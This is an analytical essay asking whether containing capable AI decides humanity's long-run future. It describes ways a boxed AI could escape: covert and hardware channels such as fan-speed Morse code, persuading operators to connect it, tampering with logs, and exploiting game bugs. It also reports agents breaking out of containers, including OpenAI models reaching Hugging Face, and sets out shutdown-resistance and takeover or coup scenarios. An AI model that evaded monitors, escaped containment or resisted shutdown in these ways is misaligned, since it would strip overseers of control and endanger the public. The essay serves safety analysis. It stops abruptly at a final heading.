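# Does containing capable AI decide the long-run future, and what does a containment failure show?

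## What it means to contain an AI system

AI containment is the practice of keeping an artificial intelligence system from affecting anything outside a set boundary, except through approved channels. A channel is any way the system can affect the world, such as a network connection or the text of an answer that somebody reads. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers have run untrusted programs inside restricted environments for half a century.

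Since about 2010, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether containment could hold a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some writers hold that whether such a system can be contained decides which long-run futures humanity can survive. That is a large claim to make about a branch of computer security, and its plausibility depends a good deal on what "contain", "long-run" and "survive" mean.

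Containment is different from alignment, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. A fully aligned system would need no barrier. Developers want one because they cannot yet tell whether a system is aligned, and finding out means running it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss this difficulty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches people at most mental tasks. They point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A container is meant to let developers run those tests safely.

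### One question and one answer

Boxing is containment at the source. It isolates the computer an AI system runs on and limits who and what the system can reach. For example, the system might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable or radio hardware. A chemist types in a question, such as which of forty compounds is most likely to block a certain enzyme. She reads the few lines of text that appear on the screen and decides what to do. The approved channels are the keyboard and the screen.

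Containment could fail at more points than the system's exits. Asking the system a question tells it something about the people outside, and Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that the operators of a superintelligence could not work out how much. The question doesn't let anything out, but it gives the system more information to use if it later tries to escape.

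The software that restricts what an AI program can touch is also a weak point. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for the common products, and every major one they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. The hardware is another weak point, because a program's computations affect the machine's heat, noise and radio emissions. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. A system that could rewrite the machine's built-in software might also leave something behind for the next test.

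The people who run the room can undo the isolation without any help from the AI. Babcock and colleagues expect some frustrated developers to set up unintended connections to work around technical problems. The chemist is also a weak point, because if she can plug in a cable, the isolation depends on her resisting persuasion and trickery.

Harm that comes through the system's answer is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the system recommends a compound, an operator makes it, and it does something terrible that no one in the room could have foreseen. Strictly speaking, the containment held, because the system used only its approved channel. If the answer instead persuades her to connect the machine to the internet, the system can act beyond its boundary and the containment has failed. People who say that a box "would not work" may mean either kind of case.

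Operators judge whether a system is contained by using logs and monitoring tools, so a system that could alter those could look well contained when it was not. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues define containment as both preventing unauthorised tampering with the environment and keeping the observations made during a test trustworthy. An air gap, meaning physical disconnection from all networks, helps prevent some tampering but does nothing to keep the observations trustworthy.

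A system can break containment without being hostile. The same paper describes a very capable system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, which is enough to set the score to the largest number its four-byte field can hold, 2<sup>31</sup> − 1. To the system, such bugs would be as much a part of the game as running and jumping. If the surrounding software then copies the score into a wider number format, the system could score even higher by getting out of the game and into the host computer. It would then have left two restricted environments, and leaving each one would have raised its score. The developers wanted good play but rewarded a high score, which is slightly different. A containment failure is any event in which a system acts beyond its boundary without approval, whatever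 the cause and whether or not harm follows.

### Three meanings of the word

So far "containment" has meant confining one system. Babcock and colleagues treat boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms in their 2017 guidelines. Boxing is better kept as the narrower term, because a developer can also try to contain a networked system by restricting its permissions and monitoring what it does.

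People also use "containment" to mean hardening the world against a system that has already escaped. If banks fix their software and laboratories check who is ordering dangerous materials, for example, an escaped system can do less. The essay *option control* relates this to boxing by noting that an agent's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment, so people can narrow them by working on either. Boxing limits the system's options in the local environment, where developers intend to build and run it, while hardening limits them in the wider world, where many more people would have to cooperate.

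In *The Coming Wave* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman uses "containment" differently, to mean the ability to monitor and restrict a whole technology, and to shut it down if necessary. He thinks this is difficult because useful technologies spread, but that humanity's survival depends on it. His example of partial success is nuclear weapons, which are expensive, hard to build and obviously lethal. Confining one AI system doesn't stop the technology from spreading, since a company might confine its own system flawlessly while a competitor publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download. Conversely, a treaty could limit the most capable systems to a single laboratory, and that laboratory's only system could still get out.

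An argument about one kind of containment does not apply to the others without extra premises. A broken barrier at one company is evidence about confining systems, and perhaps about how careful that company is, but it is very weak evidence about whether governments could slow the spread of AI. In the technical dispute over superintelligence, "containment" without qualification nearly always means confining a single system.

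### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one of a larger family of methods. According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, he starts from the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to do what you want. Building an advanced AI involves this problem twice, between a sponsor and the developers and between the developers and the AI. People usually handle it with contracts and supervision, but Bostrom does not think developers can rely on watching how the AI behaves. Their remaining options are to limit what it can do, which he calls capability control, or to shape what it aims at, which he calls motivation selection. Alfonseca and colleagues set out the methods under each heading.

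| Class | Method | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the system physically or restrict its information, and limit its sensors and actuators |
| | Incentives | Make the system depend on a reward that humans control |
| | Stunting | Run it on weaker hardware or poorer data |
| | Tripwires | Set triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical principles into it |
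| | Domesticity | Teach it to behave within certain constraints |
| | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules |
| | Augmentation | Add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain |

The classes overlap more than the table suggests. Incentives count as capability control, but they work only if the system values the reward. Domesticity counts as motivation selection, but it could include a goal of staying inside the box, which would reinforce a barrier. Armstrong groups the methods differently, with a separate category called "checks and balances" for those that catch bad behaviour early.

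The methods also depend on one another. A tripwire is of little use if the system can remove it, and Babcock and colleagues argue in the 2017 guidelines that a container with internal barriers could prevent this and could also keep the system from learning what the tripwires are. They see containment as a place to test systems while researchers work on more durable properties, such as a disposition to let people find and fix the system's faults, and not as a long-term solution. Armstrong says that a complete solution on the motivation side would solve the whole problem, which nobody claims about boxes. According to a commentary on Bostrom's book from the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, methods of either class must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have an advantage that no one can take away.

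### From leaking programs to leakproof worlds

The technical problem is older than any serious prospect of superintelligence. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addressed a commercial worry about a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own confidential data. Protection systems of the time could already stop the program from reading his other files, but it might still send its owner the data he had given it. Such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a wrong result.

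Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. It might save the data in a file that the program's owner can open. It might encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. Or it might vary how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with a suitable code it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. He sorted these routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

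A confined program cannot leak anything if it is forbidden to call any other program, but Lampson dismissed this "total isolation" as impractical. Under his weaker rules, any untrusted program that the confined one calls must also be confined. The customer must also determine in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. A customer who found this too expensive could accept some leakage and limit its rate. These measures require a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

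His adversary was a person, the program's owner, who had built the leak into the program and was waiting outside to receive the secrets. An AI system might need no accomplice, and it might find routes that no one had planned. Its operators also have to worry about anything the system might cause, not just leaked secrets.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered how to contain the singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. In his ideal "leakproof" singularity, this would happen inside a simulated world from which nothing leaks, and people would inspect the result before letting anything out. He thought this was unattainable, if only because observing such a world already lets information out. He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, with as little information about humans as possible going in.

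Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, turned this ideal into a defined problem, the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He thought the protocol might delay the harm, and in his later essay he hoped only to give researchers "a little more time". He also held that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, welcomed the link Yampolskiy had drawn to Lampson but doubted the prohibition. He wrote that somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. This point about the spread of the technology is a strong argument against any plan that relies only on a box.

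*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the most natural candidate for boxing, an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. The chemist's machine is one. The paper finds considerable difficulties even there. Armstrong's companion paper gives a reason to persist. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would all want different values in an AI that acts for itself, but they could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This shows why a box can seem the easier engineering target, though the agreement may be weaker than it sounds. The groups would still quarrel over who gets to ask the questions, and Armstrong grants that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively.

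### What counts as surviving

The long-run outcome is the condition that humanity, or whatever succeeds it, ends up in over centuries and longer. A survivable future is a course of events in which humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control over its future. This is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom calls an existential risk, which Armstrong paraphrases as the possibility that humanity "is annihilated or has its potential drastically curtailed indefinitely". By this definition, a future with a century of wars and poverty is survivable if people can still recover from it, but a future in which people live comfortably under machines that nobody can ever overrule is not survivable.

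A small permanent loss can outweigh a large temporary one. Suppose a civilisation produces one unit of value a year and would otherwise last 10,000 years. A catastrophe that destroys 90% of its yearly value for fifty years, followed by full recovery, loses 45 units in total. A 10% loss that never recovers adds up to 1,000. This comparison gives later years the same weight as early ones. With a discount of 3% a year, the temporary catastrophe loses about 23 units and the permanent one about 3. People who care much less about the distant future will therefore find this reason for focusing on permanence unconvincing, at least for partial losses.

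Another reason does not depend on the discount rate. Engineers make things safe largely by letting them fail and repairing what broke, and an irreversible failure ends that process. Babcock and colleagues note in the 2017 guidelines that developers are very unlikely to get such software right on the first try, and that many of the predicted scenarios allow no second chance. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that failures of narrow AI, built for one kind of task, are about as serious as ordinary security breaches, while those of general AI have a "fundamentally different impact". That distinction is too sharp if it covers every failure of a general system. If operators notice that the system has crossed its boundary, shut it down and repair the barrier, the loss is ordinary and they can learn from it. People fear the case where the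 system gets out and no one can bring it back.

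## The argument that containment decides which futures are survivable

The fear of an escape that nobody can reverse leads to a much larger claim, that containment decides which futures humanity can survive. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A very capable AI system may have aims that its developers did not intend.
2. While the system stays inside a boundary, people can find such errors and correct them, or put the system aside.
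3. Once the system acts outside the boundary, its errors may be irreversible.
4. Humanity's survival therefore depends on the boundary holding until people can trust the system's aims.

Different writers supply the different steps of the argument, and some of them reject its conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes the strongest claim about wrong aims. In *The Problem* (2024), it argues that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. MIRI's researchers argue that training acts on observable behaviour, and that nobody has a reliable way to put a particular goal into a system or check that it is there. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that served them well until people invented junk food.

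Babcock and colleagues assume much less, only that developers will be unsure of an early AGI's motives, and they rely on the second step to resolve that doubt. But they also warn that a system that knows it is being tested will probably have a motive to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about learning from tests. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), he notes that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that.

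The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are the main proponents of the claim about irreversibility, and Mustafa Suleyman comes closest to holding the conclusion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree that safeguards must be in place before each step up in capability. Like the conclusion, their proposal would delay progress until there is trust, though the safeguards need not involve containment.

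### Necessary, sufficient or most important

"Survival depends on the boundary" could mean at least three things. Containment might be necessary, so that humanity cannot survive without it. It might be sufficient, so that humanity survives if the boundary holds. Or changing it might alter the long-run outcome more than changing any other factor would.

A factor can be necessary without having much leverage. Breathable air is necessary for surviving an operation, but no hospital improves its survival rate by working on the air, because the air is already fine. A factor can also have great leverage without being necessary. Most people who don't wear a seat belt get home safely, but persuading them to wear one may be the cheapest way to save lives.

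The four steps don't establish that containment is necessary. A developer might build an aligned system at the first attempt, perhaps by luck, and then a containment failure would do no harm. The steps don't establish that containment is sufficient either, since developers might find a fault in a contained system and release it anyway. They better support the claim about leverage, but assessing that claim requires comparing containment with the alternatives.

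### Suleyman's version

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman argues that containing powerful technologies looks impossible and that humanity must nevertheless achieve it. His reasons are that these technologies tend to spread, that nobody can uninvent them, and that people put them to uses their makers never expected. His two claims are consistent because "must" means that survival requires containment, and a requirement may be impossible to meet. Taken literally, they imply that we should expect disaster, but Suleyman treats them as a reason to try harder. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) described his campaign for governments to license powerful AI systems.

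His later statements are more about the systems themselves. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which he wrote as head of Microsoft's AI division, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes containing a system ("secure and control") from aligning it, which means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He thinks humanity needs both. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met no one with a reassuring answer to how they could do this. He calls containment and alignment "basics but not enough".

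Suleyman proposes building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects these to be easier to contain and align. This makes the argument less daunting because the systems to be contained are narrower, but the proposal works only if they are useful enough that developers don't build general ones too. He acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster.

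In a Bloomberg interview, which TelecomTalk dates to 12 December 2025, he committed Microsoft to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* also quotes him as calling containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools.

In January 2026 he went further and urged the industry to put containment before full alignment, as LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reported. This is a claim about which should come first, and it doesn't imply that containment matters more. Of the three readings, Suleyman's statements fit necessity best. They give little indication of whether additional effort would do more good in containment or in alignment.

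### Yudkowsky's version

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, divides the future into a time Before any AI could kill everyone and a time After. According to the book's online resources, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers have to align a system Before, while mistakes are survivable, and that alignment then has to hold in conditions they have never been able to test.

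The boundary here is a level of power, not a wall around a computer. A strong box could postpone the dangerous moment, because a system that could overpower humanity from the open internet might be harmless in a locked room. Developers would then get more attempts in which failure is survivable. But a system able to defeat its box has already crossed into After, even if it is still inside. Containment therefore gives developers more practice, but they still face the real test only once. MIRI's researchers accept that the aims may be wrong and that the escape may be final, but they don't expect the practice to teach developers enough, and they want governments to halt development.

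*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) defends the idea with cases from engineering and war. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could repair its software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 they sent it an update to help its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, so the engineers could not undo the error. For containment, the equivalent would be a fault that disables the off switch or the monitoring.

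Yudkowsky's other space example is the Mars Observer, which went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. He also cites the Maginot Line. France prepared its border defences for eleven years and expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes. The army got through quickly, and France had no chance to rebuild the line. He argues that many small recoverable errors can add up to a project that people can attempt only once.

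Critics have often replied that developers can learn a great deal before the dangerous attempt. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, complained that Yudkowsky shifts between claiming that the first critical attempt at alignment has to succeed and claiming that developers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question was always whether people can learn enough. France, for example, learned from the First World War but was still defeated in 1940. Put this way, the disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, and cases from rocketry can't settle that.

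### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the steps fit together. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let *a* be the chance that a system is aligned, and *c* the chance that containment holds if it is not. Let *r* be the chance that developers then fix a contained fault or shelve the system, and *s* the chance that humanity survives a misaligned system getting out. The chance of a survivable future is

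S = a + (1 − a)[c r + (1 − c)s].

The formula relies on two crude assumptions, that an aligned system always leads to survival and that every case in which developers neither fix nor shelve a faulty system is lost. People could do terrible things with an aligned system, for example, and in other accounts, how people use such systems decides the long-run outcome.

Suppose that a = 0.5, c = 0.5, r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and imagine a hundred such systems, each in its own world. Fifty are aligned. Containment holds for twenty-five of the fifty misaligned systems, and developers deal with twenty of those. The other twenty-five escape, and humanity survives five of the escapes. Humanity therefore survives in 75 worlds, so S = 0.75. If c rises to 0.9, containment holds for forty-five of the misaligned systems, developers deal with thirty-six of those, and humanity survives one of the five escapes,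 so S rises to 0.87.

The gain per unit of better containment is (1 − a)(r − s). The factor 1 − a appears because containment helps only when the system is misaligned. The factor r − s is how much better off people are with a faulty system contained than with it loose. If developers would release the system regardless, or if humanity could easily survive an escape, r − s is small and even excellent containment achieves little. r − s could even be negative, if a period of apparently successful containment persuaded people to hand a faulty system more power than it could have seized.

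The same formula can be used to test the claims about whether containment is necessary or sufficient. In this example, S is still 0.6 with no containment and rises to 0.9 with perfect containment. The remaining 0.1 comes entirely from faults that developers failed to deal with. Containment would be strictly necessary only if a and s were both zero, and sufficient without guaranteed alignment only if r were one.

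How much a small improvement in a factor raises S depends on the starting point. The table gives the gain per unit (the slope of S) for each factor, with r = 0.8 and s = 0.2 throughout.

| Factor improved | a = 0.5, c = 0.5 | a = 0.1, c = 0.5 | a = 0.5, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (*a*) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Containment (*c*) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Fixing or shelving (*r*) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
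| Surviving an escape (*s*) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

When half of all systems are aligned and containment holds half the time, improving alignment helps more than improving containment. When only a tenth are aligned, improving containment helps slightly more. With these values of r and s, containment is the better one to improve whenever c exceeds a by more than a third. Each safeguard backs up the other, so strengthening one helps most where the other is weak. Less expectedly, the right-hand column shows that once containment holds nine times in ten, the most helpful improvement is in what developers do with the faults they have caught. A company with very good containment but no willingness to shelve a profitable system would gain more from changing that than from improving containment further.

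Slopes also leave out how much work it takes to raise a or c. If a year's work could raise a by 0.02 or c by 0.1, then in the left-hand column the work on alignment would add 0.01 to S and the work on containment 0.03, although alignment has the steeper slope. Anyone who calls containment the deciding factor is therefore implicitly making a claim about how tractable it is.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a superintelligence. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Those doubts are about a and s, and a reader who is unsure of both has no basis yet for ranking containment against alignment.

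### Whether an escape is irreversible

The case for a low s rests on the claim that a misaligned system that escaped containment would try to stay out. MIRI's researchers argue that a system pursuing a goal will treat any attempt to change that goal or shut the system down as an obstacle, because either would stop it from pursuing the goal. The argument requires only a goal and enough ability to recognize obstacles to it, not a survival instinct.

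An attempt can fail, though. Carlsmith ties the critical attempt to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before any system has such an advantage, an escape may be expensive and frightening, but people can repair the damage. If s is 0.7, for instance, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 increases S by only 0.02, compared with 0.12 in the original example. The argument for containment is therefore much stronger for systems that could overpower the world than for those that could only damage part of it.

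Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which AI could reach that point. One system might take over alone, a group might coordinate, or many systems might each seize some power without coordinating, and humans might lose control because they could not correct all of them in time. He thinks people may be able to prevent a single system from taking over by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. An uncoordinated takeover is harder to rule out. If one system escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have recovered from the first escape by then, but they may not have if the escapes are days apart.

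So a single number for s leaves out a lot, because whether humanity survives one escape depends on how many other systems are loose and whether the first escape encourages others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. On Viking 1, the rate of correction fell to zero. In the Ardennes, the French overestimated their own speed and underestimated the Germans'. On this reading, whether an escape is irreversible depends on both the system and the people responding to it, so faster detection would make some otherwise irreversible escapes reversible.

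A failure can also be irreversible and still be very unlikely. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. Someone who drinks a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but it's still reasonable to drink bottled water because it is almost never poisoned. People have also sometimes succeeded at a complex task on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, by practising in conditions that were similar enough but less dangerous. The worry about AI therefore also depends on the claim that practice inside the boundary won't be similar enough to conditions outside it.

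That claim also bears on r. Suppose that among a hundred faulty systems that stay contained, developers shelve twenty and appear to fix sixty, which gives r = 0.8. If half of those repairs fail once the systems are released, r is really 0.5, and the gain from raising c to 0.9 falls from 0.12 to 0.06. There is little evidence about the true proportion. Reed (2026) summarises a June interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

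### Whether the factors are independent

The calculations so far change one factor at a time, but in practice one cause may change several. Suleyman (2026) gives an example in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that describes their moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that a system which believes it may be conscious, and may have rights, will be harder to align and to contain. If he is right, this single training decision lowers both a and c.

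He offers no experiment to support this, and the incident he cites isn't one. In that incident, groups of AI agents broke out of their containers while pursuing a high benchmark score, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had also believed they had rights. The breakout suggests that agents can escape containment without that belief. But the general point about shared causes doesn't depend on his example, because a company that rushes its training may well rush its security too.

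A company's overall containment record can also overstate c. Suppose that 90% of its systems are aligned and never test the boundary, and that the boundary holds for 95% of all its systems. The 5% that got out must then come from the other 10%, which are misaligned. Half of the misaligned systems escaped, so the formula should use a c of 0.5 rather than 0.95.

Capability is probably the most important shared cause. A more capable system might be harder to align, contain, repair and survive. The next table also uses invented numbers, with half of all systems modest and half formidable. The averages are the same as in the original example.

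| | *a* | *c* | *r* | *s* | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest systems | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.985 |
| Formidable systems | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.163 |
| Average across both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.574 |
| Formula applied to the averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.750 |

Treating the factors as independent puts the outlook at 0.75 when the true figure is 0.57, because the boxes hold mostly for systems that were aligned anyway. The ranking of the factors also changes. For the formidable systems, alignment has a slope of 0.93 and containment 0.63, even though only a tenth of those systems are aligned. When a box fails nine times in ten and nobody survives an escape, the outcome depends almost entirely on the system's aims. Someone who expects superintelligence to look like this could accept that aims may be wrong and that escapes are final, and still conclude that containment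 is not the deciding factor.

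## Other accounts of what decides the long-run outcome

If containment mostly fails against the most capable systems, alignment looks more likely to be the deciding factor, but the case for alignment doesn't depend on that failure. Suppose a company keeps a misaligned superintelligence perfectly confined for ten years. The delay doesn't improve the long-run outcome if nobody can use it to repair the system or build a better one. People who reason this way can accept that an escape would be final, but they deny that confining a faulty system lets people correct it.

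MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding and methods, whatever barrier they put around it. MIRI's researchers also give a reason to think the time for useful study may be short. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to surpassing every human player in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI improves at open-ended work. But if progress there is even roughly this fast, the systems that developers have studied will soon stop resembling the one they are worried about.

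However, the contained systems could do some of the repair work. Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects people to set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. At a hundred times human speed, a million copies would do a hundred million years of thinking in one year. Systems aligned well enough to make some progress can help build better-aligned successors, which will make more. Less aligned systems will make little progress, and some may sabotage the work while pretending to help. So containment could give developers a lot of useful time, but only if their systems are already fairly trustworthy or they can check the work of systems that aren't.

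Time can also be valuable when a company can't fix its system. The company may leave the system in the box, and humanity is then safe from it for as long as the box holds. Whether this is enough depends on what the company's rivals build.

### Rivals and downloadable models

Chalmers expected somebody to build an unconfined system sooner or later, because one laboratory's box does not confine another laboratory's system. The problem is most acute with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes strip out such a model's guardrails, and that once a model is public it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy. The containment argument is about whether an existing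 boundary will hold, but a downloadable model has no boundary unless each user sets one up.

This became a political dispute in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the first to sign, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Nvidia then led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. The companies' best argument came from Hugging Face, which said it had been able to detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help.

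Anthropic joined neither effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban, but he feared cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a built-in advantage. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before its release.

How much one company can achieve by containing its models depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. In July, Perrigo reported a common view that open models were three to six months behind the models that had broken into Hugging Face and that OpenAI was still testing internally.

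If a company contains a new system for two years while it looks for faults, and open models are six months behind, then for the last eighteen months anyone can download a system about as capable as the contained one. Even a one-year lead would be short compared with the decades that containment might have to last.

A short lead can still be useful, because a company could spend those months using its contained system to find flaws in widely used software, so that people can repair them before attackers get a similar model. Beyond that, the outcome depends more on whether governments can impose binding rules on every developer than on how well any one company contains its own system. Such rules are closer to what Suleyman means by containment.

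### Who controls an obedient system

Even if governments bound every developer, and every powerful system stayed securely contained and did exactly what its operators told it, a few people would still be giving the orders. Davidson and his co-authors argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. They worry about systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties planted during development, and leaders with sole access to the most capable systems.

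AI could replace the people rulers have always needed to carry out their orders, which is dangerous because those people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population those people come from. Machines that did the same work and always obeyed would remove this check. A president who today needs thousands of soldiers to go along with a coup might need only a handful of engineers.

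If this is right, humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system escaped containment. Strict containment might even make a coup easier, because it limits how many people have access to the system, and exclusive access is one of the dangers Davidson and his co-authors describe. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, an essay from a research training programme, explains how such a regime could last. A dictator with automated forces would not have to fear mutinies, strikes or protests, and if he had written the laws, AI systems that faithfully enforced them could keep him in power.

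Most people would not call a future survivable if nearly everyone were permanently subject to a few rulers. Some humans would still be in control, but that future would fit the definition only if "humanity" could mean a group that small.

Containment still matters. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to keep it in check. They would also have to connect it to weapons or communications, which means releasing it from containment. A container that opens only when several independent people agree would therefore restrain its owners as well as the system. It would not stop plotters who already controlled all of those people, so choosing them would matter as much as the engineering.

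### Losing influence without an escape

People could also lose control even if nobody tries to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. The need for work may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. They put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy, and say labour has received around 60% of income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer get most of their money from wages, and governments would no longer depend on workers' taxes. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

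This account describes a process with no dramatic event, in which every AI system might follow its instructions throughout. A firm whose managers check every AI decision loses business to one whose managers don't. The winning firm spends some of its profits lobbying for looser rules. The government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, which replaces their income but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

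A containment log would not record any of this as a failure. When a bank lets an AI system approve loans, the bank adds an approved channel, and the system stays within its boundary when it uses that channel. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that an intact boundary does not make humanity safe, because people may keep expanding what AI systems are allowed to do until little is left under human control.

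Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a reply to this paper. He finds the paper's scenario most convincing when it involves either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over the rest. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. The leaders of the most powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everybody losing power after researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The podcast host Robert Wiblin put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, asking why the profits wouldn't make people richer and more powerful than ever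 if they own all the AIs. Duvenaud agreed that it was a great idea to try to set up protections of this kind.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight routes to a permanent loss of control that remain even if researchers know how to build powerful systems that shut down when asked. In one, any organisation that switches off its AI loses out to those that leave theirs on, so each owner wants the others to go first and nobody does. In another, people depend on AI for so much that switching it off would itself be a catastrophe.

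Whether owners could escape such a trap depends on how many there are and how often they deal with one another. Davidson expects a few players who deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable. He also tries to construct the most plausible story in which everyone loses. It involves about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models, and he finds it more convincing than he had expected. His objection is a good argument against the claim that every human loses power, but people who own no capital would lose their influence in his version too.

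### Resistance, slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

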